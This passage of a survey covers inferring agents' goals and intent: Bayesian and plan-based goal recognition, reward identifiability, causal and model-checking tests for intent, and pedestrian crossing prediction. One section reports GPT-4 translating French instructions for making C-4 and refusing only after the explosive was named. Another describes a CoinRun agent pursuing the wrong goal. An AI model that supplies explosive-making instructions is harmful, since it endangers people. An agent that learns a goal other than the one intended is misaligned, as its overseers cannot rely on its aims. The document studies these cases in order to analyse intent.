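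The maze model also assumes that the agent can see its whole environment. If a parked van hides the gap from the woman, her standing still is not evidence that she doesn't want to cross. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a version of the model that infers goals and beliefs together. In this version, each action depends on what the agent believes, and each belief depends on what the agent has been able to observe. "Wants to cross but has not seen the gap" then becomes a separate hypothesis, which predicts standing still very well. The calculation takes much longer, because the software has to evaluate every combination of goal, belief and state of the world that could have produced the behaviour.

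### Comparing the cheapest plans

Researchers in automated planning reached a similar idea independently. In their first version, from 2009, a goal survived only if the observed actions fitted an optimal plan for it, so one detour could eliminate the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced this test in 2010 with a comparison of two costs. One is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal and includes the observed actions in order. The other is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal but does not fit the observations. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, O the observations and G the goal, then

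P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−βΔ)

The smaller Δ is, the better the goal predicts what the observer saw.

Plan costs should be compared for the same goal, because otherwise a nearby goal would tend to seem more probable than a distant one whatever the agent did. Including the plan that avoids the observed actions helps distinguish between goals that those actions fit equally well. Suppose an agent on a grid can move only up, down, left or right, and its first move is up. One possible goal is straight above it, and two others are above it to the left and right. Moving up is on a shortest path to all three. But an agent heading for either side goal could have started sideways without needing any extra moves, while one heading straight up would have needed two extra moves to avoid that first step. With equal priors and β = 1, the goal straight above gets a probability of 0.47 and the other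 two get 0.27 each.

In a longer example, an agent moves across an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals. Its path is not a shortest route to any of them, so the 2009 method would have rejected all six. After six steps, the shortest route to goal A that fits the path has a length of about 11.2, against 8.1 for the shortest that does not, so the path looks like a long detour. For goal C the difference is only 0.8, which makes C a better explanation. The agent is actually heading for goal E, which is clearly the most likely goal after step 11.

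The method simplifies by comparing only the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan that does not. If four equally good plans lead to a goal and only one fits the observations, the observations should be a third as likely as their absence. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that their formula makes the two equally likely.

The method was tested on six sets of problems. In one, the recogniser had to infer which of 20 words someone was spelling by stacking lettered blocks. Given a tenth of the actions, it always ranked the true word first or tied for first when it used an optimal planner, but on average six words shared first place. This took about 20 minutes per problem on the hardware of the time. With a greedy planner, it took under a minute but never ranked the true word first. Given half the actions, it ranked the true word first or tied for first 54% of the time with the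 greedy planner and every time with the optimal planner, which now left about two words tied on average.

### What a pause is worth

When an agent acts can be evidence as well as what it does. Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, isolated timing with a card game called *The Mind*. Two players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and have to play them all in ascending order without communicating. Apart from the cards already played and their own hand, all they have to go on is how long the other player has been silent. A partner with a low card would probably have played it by now, so silence is evidence that her lowest card is high:

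P(lowest card is k | silent until t) ∝ P(silent until t | lowest card is k) × P(lowest card is k)

With the settings the team used for its software partners, the probability of ten seconds of silence at the start of a round is about 0.02 if the lowest card is 10 and 0.78 if it is 40. The chance to play a card corresponds to the gap in traffic in the kerb example.

In an experiment, 150 people played the game with software partners that followed different rules. People generally did best with partners that reasoned about silence in this way. Their own timing fitted a Bayesian rule best when the partner was Bayesian or adjusted its tempo to theirs, but a fixed waiting time fitted better with simpler partners. Between the first and last thirds of the game, people's error rate fell from 14.6% to 10.7% with a Bayesian partner that adjusted its tempo, and from 18.8% to 12.6% with a tempo-adjusting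 partner that simply waited longer for higher cards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, playing through text prompts, started with fewer errors but improved less, from 10.0% to 7.2% with the first partner and from 9.5% to 9.4% with the second. Some language models seemed to respond to how many times the software had asked them to decide, rather than to how much time had passed. A robot that did the same would interpret the same pause differently if its cameras ran at a different rate.

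People seem to rely less on pauses to infer a goal when they can also see moves. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to target positions. Their 95 participants first solved puzzles themselves, taking an average of 2.8 seconds at the key step when the goal was easy and 7.8 seconds when it was hard. They then watched another player and judged which of two goals the player had. Before seeing any moves, they gave the easy goal a probability of 0.69. This rose to 0.86 when the player moved quickly at the key step and to 0.75 when the player paused for a long time, so they still favored the easy goal after a long pause, but less strongly than after a quick move. A single informative move changed their judgments much more, shifting the probability they gave a goal from 0.56 to either 0.24 or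 0.81.

A pause can also suggest that someone is choosing between options. Psychologists often model a decision as evidence building up until it crosses a threshold, so close calls take longer. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) notes that including response times makes estimates from such models more reliable. By that logic, a woman who hesitates over a marginal gap in traffic may be more likely to want to cross than one who ignores it, because someone waiting for a bus has no reason to consider the gap. The Sokoban experiment found little sign that people reason this way. When one goal had two good routes and the other had only one, a long pause should have led people to favour the goal with two routes, but confidence in the other goal was 0.58 after a short pause and 0.56 after a long one. Adding timing to the team's best model did not improve its overall match with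 people's judgements, although it helped on the maps with an easy goal.

### Observers that move

An observer may also see nothing because it is looking in the wrong place. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) studies observers that move in order to learn more. Watching a spot on the way to every goal is nearly useless for telling the goals apart, even if the agent is certain to pass it. A spot on the way to only one goal is informative whether or not the agent appears, since an agent that doesn't appear there is probably going somewhere else. The method keeps a joint probability for the agent's location and goal, so it can use a failure to see the agent as evidence, which many other methods treat as missing data.

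The team tested this on grids with obstacles and three candidate goals. The observer could see a five-by-five-cell area in front of it. The agent chose its path using costs that the observer did not know, so its route often looked inefficient. Each of the six set-ups had 50 episodes, and the observer succeeded if it ended with a probability above 0.5 on the true goal. When the agent started nearby on a small grid, an observer that kept joint probabilities and moved towards the agent's most likely position succeeded in 82% of episodes. An observer that searched for the agent, followed it and ignored blank observations succeeded in 66%. On a large grid with the agent initially out of sight, the first observer succeeded in 60% and the second in 16%. A more general planner did worse there than the first observer, succeeding in 30%, probably because it could look only about four steps ahead.

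These agents never react to the observer, which is a large simplification. A car that edges forward to see past a parked van may make the woman stay where she is. Its software would then have to estimate how likely she was to stand still given both her goal and the car's approach.

### Layered goals and biased tests

Goals often contain smaller goals. Making a three-course meal includes making soup, which includes chopping an onion. An observer who sees only the chopping can be fairly sure that the agent is making soup but know little about dessert. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) combines this structure with Bayes' rule. Its recogniser uses a description of how each task can break down into subtasks and finally into single actions. It estimates how likely the agent is to choose a particular breakdown and to carry out the actions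 in a particular order, and how likely the observer is to have seen what it saw by that stage.

One test involved more than 1,000 possible meals. After a fifth of the actions, the new recogniser's top guess was right 10.5% of the time, against 6.0% for an older method that returns a single answer without probabilities. After two fifths, the figures were 44.0% and 32.6%, but after four fifths the older method was more accurate, at 91.5% against 80.3%. In a second set of problems, called Monroe, the true goal was among the new recogniser's top three guesses in 90% of cases after a fifth of the actions, while the older method's single answer was right in 65%. This comparison favours the new recogniser because it was allowed three guesses. The team had also removed problems on which the older method ran too long.

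The older method probably takes the lead late because planning software generated the test behaviour by searching for an optimal plan, and the method assumes that agents do the same. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that the field's standard datasets all reflect the biases of the planning software that produced them. The datasets also leave out the different routes that agents can take to the same goal.

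One study generated five plans for each goal, hid some of the actions, and tested a leading goal recogniser on what remained. The recogniser relies on landmarks, which are conditions that every plan for a goal must meet at some point. In one block-stacking example with half the actions hidden, it identified the goal from only one of the five plans. Across the dataset, with a tenth of the actions visible, 81% of the goals it selected were correct. That figure fell to 13% when success required identifying the goal from all five plans. With every action visible, this requirement lowered the figure only from 95% to 93%.

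Some of the fall is unavoidable, because succeeding five times is harder than succeeding once. When Abdelwahed and colleagues compare their results with scores on the older data, they change both the dataset and the strictness of the test, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to planner bias. Still, a recogniser that identifies a goal when an agent takes one route but misses it when the agent takes another is poorly suited to pedestrians, because they don't use a planner to choose their routes.

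### Where goal recognition breaks down

If the true goal is missing from the list, the software can become confident in a wrong one. Suppose the woman is hailing a taxi, but the software considers only crossing and waiting for a bus. After she has ignored the gap, the probability of crossing is 0.28. She then takes one step into the road with her arm raised. If the likelihood of this action is 0.1 for someone crossing and 0.002 for someone waiting for a bus, the probability of crossing jumps to 0.95, even though neither goal explains her behaviour well. Dividing by the total hides how poorly both goals fit. The software in the Tempe crash had an extreme version of this problem. Whenever it labelled the pedestrian a bicycle, the only goal it considered was travelling along the lane.

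Language models can help to write a longer list of hypotheses. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model generated 20 hypotheses about what a simulated office worker, Alice, liked to eat, and inverse planning estimated their probabilities from her choices in four scenes. She chose Thai food once. The combined system assigned a probability of 0.371 to the two hypotheses that matched her real preferences, compared with 0.047 for a language model alone. It also correctly avoided inferring that she preferred something else from the occasions when she did not choose Thai food. This is better than using a fixed list, but the system still assigned most of the probability to wrong hypotheses.

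Another approach is to compare one goal with everything else. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) does this to guide a search for plans, scoring how strongly a partial path seems directed at a given goal rather than not directed at it. These two options cover every case, so no possible goal is left out. But the software still needs some way to predict what people who are not crossing will do, which could be almost anything.

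The rationality parameter allows for random slips but handles consistent errors much less well, such as those of a child who always underestimates the speed of cars. In the Sokoban experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that a model that assumed the player plans only a little way ahead matched observers' judgements better than one that assumed near-optimal planning. So a realistic model of people's limits can help, if one exists for the situation. Even then, different combinations of goals, beliefs and errors can fit the same behaviour, and watching for longer will not always show which is correct.

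Stray actions also disrupt goal inference. Zhang and colleagues took the record of a cook making spaghetti carbonara and inserted a step that added milk to another pan. The older hierarchical method inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When they inserted a step that put spaghetti in a third pan, the method found no explanation. Their own framework should still consider the true goal possible, but with a lower probability. They could not fully test this because they had no planner that supported such insertions.

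People also change their minds. If the bus is late and the woman decides to walk instead, everything she did while waiting is now evidence against her actual goal. Baker and colleagues handled this with a prior that lets goals change over time. At the extreme, where the goal may change at any moment, the observer loses the benefit of everything it saw before the latest movement.

Sometimes the list of possible goals has to change, as when a warehouse robot moves to a new aisle. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which software first learns about an environment, then receives a new set of goals, and then has to recognise which one an agent is pursuing. Four of the six learning-based algorithms it includes can adapt to new goals in practice.

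Computing time may be the most immediate obstacle to using these methods in a car. Ramírez and Geffner's method runs a planner twice for every goal on the list. The new hierarchical recogniser keeps only the five most promising goals and still took an average of 24 seconds per meal, against 5 seconds for the older method. In 24 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 300 metres. Short routes on a known map take much less computing to plan than meals, and software can calculate many of them in advance. Another option is to train a predictor on recordings of pedestrians, so that most of the computing happens before the car sets out.

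## Testing for intent by changing the situation

Watching an agent for longer does not always reveal its goal. This problem is best known from inverse reinforcement learning, in which software uses an agent's behaviour to infer its reward function, which specifies how much each step is worth to the agent. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. These always include the function that makes every step worth zero, because every policy is then optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Even perfect knowledge of the policy therefore cannot rule out that the agent wants nothing at all.

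### Goals that fit the same behaviour

Less silly alternatives survive too. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. One way to get from one such function to another is called potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

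Here s is the state before action a, s′ is the state after it, γ is the discount on future rewards, and Φ assigns a number to each state. Suppose R gives a woman 10 for reaching the far side of the road, and Φ is 5 in the road and 0 elsewhere. Ignoring discounting, R′ gives her an extra 5 when she steps off the kerb and takes 5 away when she leaves the road. Any trip that starts and ends on a pavement has the same total under R′ as under R, so she crosses in the same way. An observer therefore can't tell whether she valued stepping into the road for its own sake.

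This ambiguity does no harm if the observer only wants to predict the best behaviour in the same environment, since all of these reward functions lead to the same choices. But Skalse's group prove that, for a wide class of data, a reward function can fit everything the observer saw and still assign arbitrary values to any action whose consequences are different in a new environment. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. A reward function learned on dry roads could therefore be almost worthless for predicting what a driver will do on ice, even though knowing someone's intent should help most when the situation changes.

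All this assumes that the agent chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, p(R). But every planner has a reversed version, −p, which treats each reward function as the original planner would treat its opposite, so

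(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A car that skilfully avoids pedestrians therefore behaves exactly like a car that wants to hit them but always chooses the action least likely to do so. Watching the two cars in more environments would not help to tell them apart, because they would behave alike in all of them.

A preference for simpler explanations does little to rule out the second one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity as the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation, and found that the reversed pair needs only a few more instructions than the original. Other odd explanations are even shorter, such as an agent with no goal that simply follows its policy. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases is probably longer, because it would have to include details such as irrelevant numbers affecting what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.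 This last part of the argument is mostly qualitative, and the whole result depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language.

Few engineers would worry about the perverse car, since they know roughly how its planner works. The result matters more in milder cases, such as a boy who keeps stepping out in front of fast cars. He may enjoy the risk, or he may want to cross safely but misjudge speed. An observer needs some prior assumption about how people make mistakes to choose between these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and argue that people must share them, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Software usually relies on a cruder assumption, such as that people are more likely to choose better actions. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models of this kind are wrong in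 most applications.

### What a second environment adds

Suppose a woman crosses the road at the same place every morning, either to reach a bakery or to walk in the shade. If she still crosses when the bakery is shut, she was probably not going there for bread. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls this kind of ambiguity "experimental" because it arises from the limited range of environments in which the observer has seen the agent. The paper treats "representational" ambiguity as separate and superficial; for example, doubling every reward changes no decision. If the observer can choose any environment, the number of environments needed to remove experimental ambiguity grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In a simple maze, the paper's method clearly outperformed methods that relied on a single environment.

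Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates, typically identifies its rewards up to a constant. Their proof applies to agents that randomise their choices according to a known formula. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a similar assumption and acknowledges that people do not follow this idealised model.

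An observer who knows an agent's goal may still not know what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows that the AI wants patients to recover and that it has correctly learned the effects of both treatments. In the original population, the first treatment works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%, so the AI prefers the second. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit the original data equally well. In one, the first treatment would work for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first would work for 80% and the second for 40%. No one can tell from the AI's past behaviour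 which model it has, so no one can predict which treatment it will choose.

Observing an agent in several environments narrows the range of choices it might make in a new one, and prediction tends to be easier when the new conditions were common in the old data. If the agent knows that something will be different but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. Bellot's group also consider a definition under which an AI intends to be fair if, by its own model, changing a person's sex or race would not change the expected result. They prove that behaviour alone can never show that an AI lacks this intention.

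### Guaranteeing an outcome and watching for a change

These results favour experiments over passive observation, though an experiment can only settle so much. The definition of intent based on expected utility suggests which experiment to run: guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent still behaves as before. Ward and colleagues turn this into a behavioural definition:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with Y fixed as under π in the settings W)

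M is a causal model of the environment, and Γ gives the policy the agent adopts in each version of it. The agent's policy in the unaltered environment is π. Y and W have the same meaning as in the earlier definition and must again be as small as possible. The agent intends the outcome if fixing it changes the agent's policy. The formula contains no utilities, so an investigator can apply it without knowing what the agent wants.

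The proof that this test agrees with the earlier definition requires the agent to adopt a best policy after every possible intervention, and to keep its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative. The second condition matters for the car that keeps its speed because slowing would invite the woman at the kerb to step out. Once something else guarantees that she will wait, slowing and keeping speed are equally good for the car. If it then keeps its speed out of habit, the test fails to detect the car's intent.

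The first condition is very hard to meet for a machine that learned its behaviour from data. Such a machine may never have met a situation in which the outcome was certain, and it might change its behaviour only because the situation is unfamiliar, in which case the test would wrongly indicate intent.

The test works well in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. The coin is at the right-hand end of the level by default, so an agent that aims for the coin behaves the same as one that aims for the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin directly in front of an agent that had learned the default game, it kept running to the end. By Ward and colleagues' test, it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many positions, stopped heading for the end when it found a coin in front of it, so by the same test it did intend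 to get the coin. A strict test would also check every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible, so their check on the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own.

The test has also been tried on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023 and that newer models have since replaced. Each result comes from a single demonstration and is now mainly of historical interest. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help instead. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended the user to get help. In another demonstration, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user mentioned a banana but not when the user mentioned an apple, which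 shows that it was not just reacting to the name of any fruit.

The test worked less well in a third case. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues think this may be a mistake, since GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it. But they also consider the possibility that GPT-4 understood the text all along and gave more weight to avoiding harm once C-4 was explicitly mentioned. In that case, it may have taught the user intentionally.

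On either reading, the extra sentence guaranteed an outcome but also changed the model's information or its preferred goal. Physical experiments have the same weakness. If an engineer puts up a barrier to guarantee that a pedestrian waits, the barrier also changes what the car's cameras record.

### How much the agent could have changed

After a crash, investigators begin with one sequence of events that they cannot rerun on the street. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare what the machine did with what it could have done. At each moment before the collision, they calculate three probabilities: the probability of a collision under the car's own policy (P), and the lowest and highest probabilities that any comparable policy could have produced (Pmin and Pmax). Two measures follow:

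scope of agency = Pmax − Pmin

intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

The scope of agency measures how much the car's choices could still affect the result. The intention quotient runs from 0, when the car is doing as much as possible to avoid the collision, to 1, when it is doing as much as possible to cause it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best driving would leave a 0.1 probability of a collision, the worst would make it 0.9, and the car's own policy makes it 0.8. The scope is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. The car could have made a collision unlikely but drove almost as dangerously as possible, which suggests intent. A moment later the car is much nearer, the possible probabilities range only from 0.90 to 0.95, and the car's policy gives 0.94. The quotient is still 0.8, but the scope is only 0.05. A collision is almost certain whatever the car does,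 so its choice is very weak evidence of intent.

For a whole sequence, the method takes a simple average of the scope and averages the quotient by weighting each moment by its scope. If the car's probability at the second moment had been 0.91, the quotient there would have fallen to 0.2. The weighted average over both moments would still be 0.84, because the second moment has very little weight.

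The three probabilities come from probabilistic model checking, in which software calculates exactly how likely a policy is to reach a given result. The software needs a model of every state the situation can be in, every action available to the car, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. In the simulated case, a car travelling at up to 5 metres per second hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk. A parked truck had hidden the pedestrian, and the road was slippery, so braking sometimes had no effect. The model has about 120,000 states. It counts the car and pedestrian as colliding even when they are 5 metres apart, so some near misses count as hits.

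Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, so that they would not be comparing the car with one that avoids collisions by staying still. They required a quotient of at least 0.75 to find intent and at most 0.25 to find no intent. Either finding also required a scope of at least 0.5.

The car's quotient over the original sequence was high, at 0.73, but its scope was only 0.18 because ice and poor visibility had left it with little influence over the result. The test was therefore inconclusive. The method then generated similar scenarios by changing the surroundings: where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. The car had much more control in some of these. Over 21 scenarios, including the original, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope 0.50,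 which counted as evidence that the car was acting to hit the pedestrian. This took about five minutes on an ordinary computer.

Two other driving policies went through the same analysis:

| Driving policy | Scenarios | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intent |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of no intent |

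The first row comes from a separate run, so its figures differ slightly from the averages above. The second policy had plenty of influence over the result, but its quotient settled near the middle, and the method reached its limit of 100 scenarios without a conclusion. The three policies were hard to tell apart in the original collision but clearly different in a single alternative scenario where the car had more control.

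The choice of scenarios is also the easiest part of the method to manipulate. Scenarios with dry roads and clear views raise the scope, and the procedure stops as soon as both averages meet the thresholds. In a real dispute, the manufacturer and the victim's family would presumably want different scenarios.

A high quotient also doesn't distinguish an aim from a side effect. A car that keeps going because it is late can come close to maximising the probability of a collision without aiming at one. Ward and colleagues' test could help here. An investigator could simulate a world in which the pedestrian gets hit whatever the car does. A car that was only in a hurry would still have a reason not to brake, but a car that was trying to hit the pedestrian would no longer have one.

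### From simulations to accident inquiries

Two years later, Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), explicitly presented the method as a tool for investigating harm after it has occurred. The thesis proposes setting the thresholds according to the legal standard of proof, so a criminal case, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, would need stronger evidence than a civil one. It also explains why an agent that intends an outcome may not pursue it optimally. The agent may have stopped training early, be balancing several goals, or have trained in a world slightly different from the real one.

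The thesis also defines a way to measure commitment. An agent counts as committed to an outcome if, from some point in the sequence on, its quotient stays high whenever the outcome is possible but not yet certain. This comes closer to the philosophers' idea of intention as something an agent sticks to, although the agent may give up when success becomes too unlikely. The case study is again a simulated collision, so it is not evidence that the method would work on a real one.

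A real inquiry would need an accurate model of the situation. If the model exaggerates how well the brakes work on ice, the car will seem to have had more control than it did. Investigators would also need the car's policy in a form the model checker can use. If the policy is a neural network, someone has to translate it, at least for the relevant situations. Investigators could in principle reconstruct the policy from recordings, but the test for intent depends on how the car would have behaved in conditions no one recorded, where such reconstructions are least reliable.

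The hardest requirement is knowing what the machine believed. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model beliefs, which is partly why they speak only of "evidence" of intent. In the Tempe crash, ignoring beliefs could lead to a false finding of intent. An analyst who put the true positions of the car and the woman into the model would probably get a high quotient and a large scope, because the car did almost nothing while it could probably still have avoided her. But the software had not recognised her as a pedestrian. To avoid this error, investigators would have to rebuild the model from what the software had registered at each moment, much of which NTSB was able to reconstruct.

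Another option is to examine the designers' choices. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of an algorithm, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. Investigators could then rely on design documents instead of reconstructing what the machine believed. But designers and machines can have different aims. The designers of the first CoinRun agent wanted it to collect the coin, and the agent learned to run past the coin.

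## Predicting what pedestrians intend

A car approaching a crosswalk has only a second or two to judge whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out. Most researchers train a neural network on dashcam recordings in advance, so on the road it only has to estimate from the last half-second of video how likely the pedestrian is to cross.

### Inside a crossing predictor

*Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical predictor called ADAPT. For each of 16 consecutive video frames, it receives a close-up of the pedestrian, a depth map of the close-up, a depth map of the whole scene, and a map that labels each part of the scene by type, such as road or vehicle. It also receives 41 numbers: the car's speed, four coordinates for the box around the pedestrian, and 36 values that describe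 her pose. ADAPT has no separate input for gaze, so it must infer where she is looking from the close-up and the position of her head.

One part of the network condenses the images, and another tracks how the 41 numbers change from frame to frame. A third part combines the two, and the network outputs the probability that she will start to cross one to two seconds later. ADAPT counts 0.5 or more as "will cross". The whole calculation takes about 17 milliseconds.

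A predictor like this assumes that the pedestrian has already been detected and tracked for half a second. In the datasets, annotators have drawn the boxes around pedestrians. In the Tempe crash, the car's software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) cites the crash as a reason to predict further ahead, but a longer horizon would hardly have helped, because a crossing predictor would have had no recognised pedestrian as input.

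### "Wants to cross" and "will cross"

Most predictors learn from one of two datasets. The older, *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2016), contains 346 short clips cut from about 240 hours of driving footage, most of them filmed in Kremenchuk, Ukraine. Annotators logged when people walked, stood, looked or crossed. They also labeled intent, but crudely. They marked bystanders who did not interact with the car, or who seemed irrelevant, as having no intent to cross, and everyone else as intending to cross. Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, considered these intent labels too biased to use.

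The second dataset, *PIE* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019), relies on viewers' judgements. It contains six hours of daytime traffic filmed in downtown Toronto, with a short clip of each of 1,842 pedestrians that usually ends 1.5 to 3 seconds before the person crosses or drops out of view. Fifteen viewers per clip answered "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale. Agreement was high for the average of ten online viewers, at 0.93 out of 1, but this implies only about 0.57 for a single viewer. Viewers had trouble judging people who were looking at their phones near the kerb, and scenes with bus stops close to crossings.

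Agreement among viewers does not show that they were right. Rasouli and colleagues acknowledge that checking this would have required interviewing people on the street. The "will cross" label is more reliable because it records whether the person crossed in front of the car that was filming. By these labels, 512 people wanted to cross and did, 898 wanted to but did not, and 430 did not want to. Nearly two thirds of those who seemed to want to cross did not do so in front of the car. Some may have waited for it to pass, and others may have wanted to cross a different street at the same junction. Viewers failed to notice the intention of only two people who crossed.

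A third dataset, *PSI* (2021), treats intent as something that can change from moment to moment. Its 74 annotators judged frame by frame whether the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the car, and gave reasons whenever their estimate changed. "Intent" in this field can therefore mean a lasting wish to reach the other side, a momentary readiness to step in front of a particular car, or, in many papers, the crossing itself, which is what ADAPT predicts despite having "intention" in its title.

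### What accuracy hides

High accuracy can mean very little if most people in a dataset do the same thing. The table compares ADAPT with two simple baselines, one that always gives the more common answer and a network given only the last frame of video. *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction*, by Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, tested the second baseline and set the field's standard task, which is to use half a second of video to predict whether a pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen crosser a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-crosser, so guessing scores 0.5.

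| Dataset | Always the more common answer | Single frame | ADAPT | ADAPT's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 72% | 71% | 92% | 0.90 |
| JAAD, everyone visible | 82% | 82% | 91% | 0.85 |
| JAAD, people with behaviour labels | 72% | 59% | 74% | 0.70 |

The first column uses counts of pedestrians in the whole dataset, so the figures for the test clips may differ by several points. ADAPT is clearly better than both baselines on PIE. On the people JAAD labels for behaviour, most of whom cross, it does little better than a program that always predicts a crossing. (The paper's abstract gives an AUC of 0.73 for this group, but its results table gives 0.70.)

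Estimating whether someone wants to cross is harder. Rasouli and Kotseruba tested four models on sorting PIE's pedestrians into "wants to cross", "unsure" and "does not want to". The models were right 70% to 76% of the time, but 75% of the test samples were in the "wants to cross" group. When each group counted equally, the scores were between 0.41 and 0.45, not far above the 0.33 expected from guessing.

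A model's prediction for the same pedestrian can also change from moment to moment. The best of the four models at predicting crossings was right 91% of the time when Rasouli and Kotseruba averaged its accuracy for each pedestrian. That fell to 80% when it had to stay correct for the full two seconds or so that they tested. A car that acted on every change would brake and then release the brakes for the same person.

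Prediction accuracy also depends heavily on the car's own speed. The same model's average precision, which measures how well it ranks people who cross above people who don't, fell from 0.95 when the car was stationary to 0.16 when it was going faster than 30 km/h. Part of this fall occurred because fewer people cross in front of fast cars. People crossed in 79% of the test samples with a stationary car but only 4% of those with a fast one, so guessing would score about 0.79 and 0.04. Above 30 km/h, the model still does much better than guessing, but most of its alarms would be false.

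### Attention, context and the pedestrian's own view

Some newer systems use more of what a human driver would notice. Ashayer and colleagues use a transformer, a kind of network that learns how its inputs relate to one another. They give it the pedestrian's attention (gaze, head direction, hesitation), her position, the traffic situation, and combinations such as looking while stepping. On the first version of *PSI*, with 110 videos, the model reached an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.86 for the best earlier model with a reported AUC. On the larger second version, with 204 videos, its AUC was 0.79.

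The first result probably overstates what such a system could do in a car. Some of the inputs come from annotators' written explanations of their own judgements of intent, so the network learns to predict a judgement partly from the reasons for it. A car on the road would have no annotator to write these explanations. Removing the situation inputs, which include an encoding of that text, lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.79, while removing the attention inputs lowered it only to 0.93.

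In *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) predict crossings from the pedestrian's own view. Participants in virtual reality walked through a space shared with automated shuttles. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, used two seconds of first-person video to predict whether the participant would cross or yield within the next second.

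| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always "yield" | 57% |
| Best model without extra training | 63% |
| Transformer trained for the task | 73% |
| Best vision-language model after training on video alone | 79% |

Adding the pedestrian's eye-tracking and movement data raised the best result to about 83%. Asking an untrained model to reason step by step made it less accurate. In one case the models missed that a shuttle had stopped for the pedestrian, which she would need to know. These were small models, with at most eight billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. The approach also needs a camera on the pedestrian's head and a way to send its predictions to the car, so it seems more useful for smart glasses that advise the wearer.

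### Looking four seconds ahead

Vinkestijn and You argue that a prediction horizon of one to two seconds is too short. They calculate that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds between 30 and 70 km/h. Software can react faster, so a self-driving car may need somewhat less warning. Kotseruba and colleagues had rejected longer horizons as impractical because people and streets are too unpredictable. Recent work such as *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) still uses one to two seconds.

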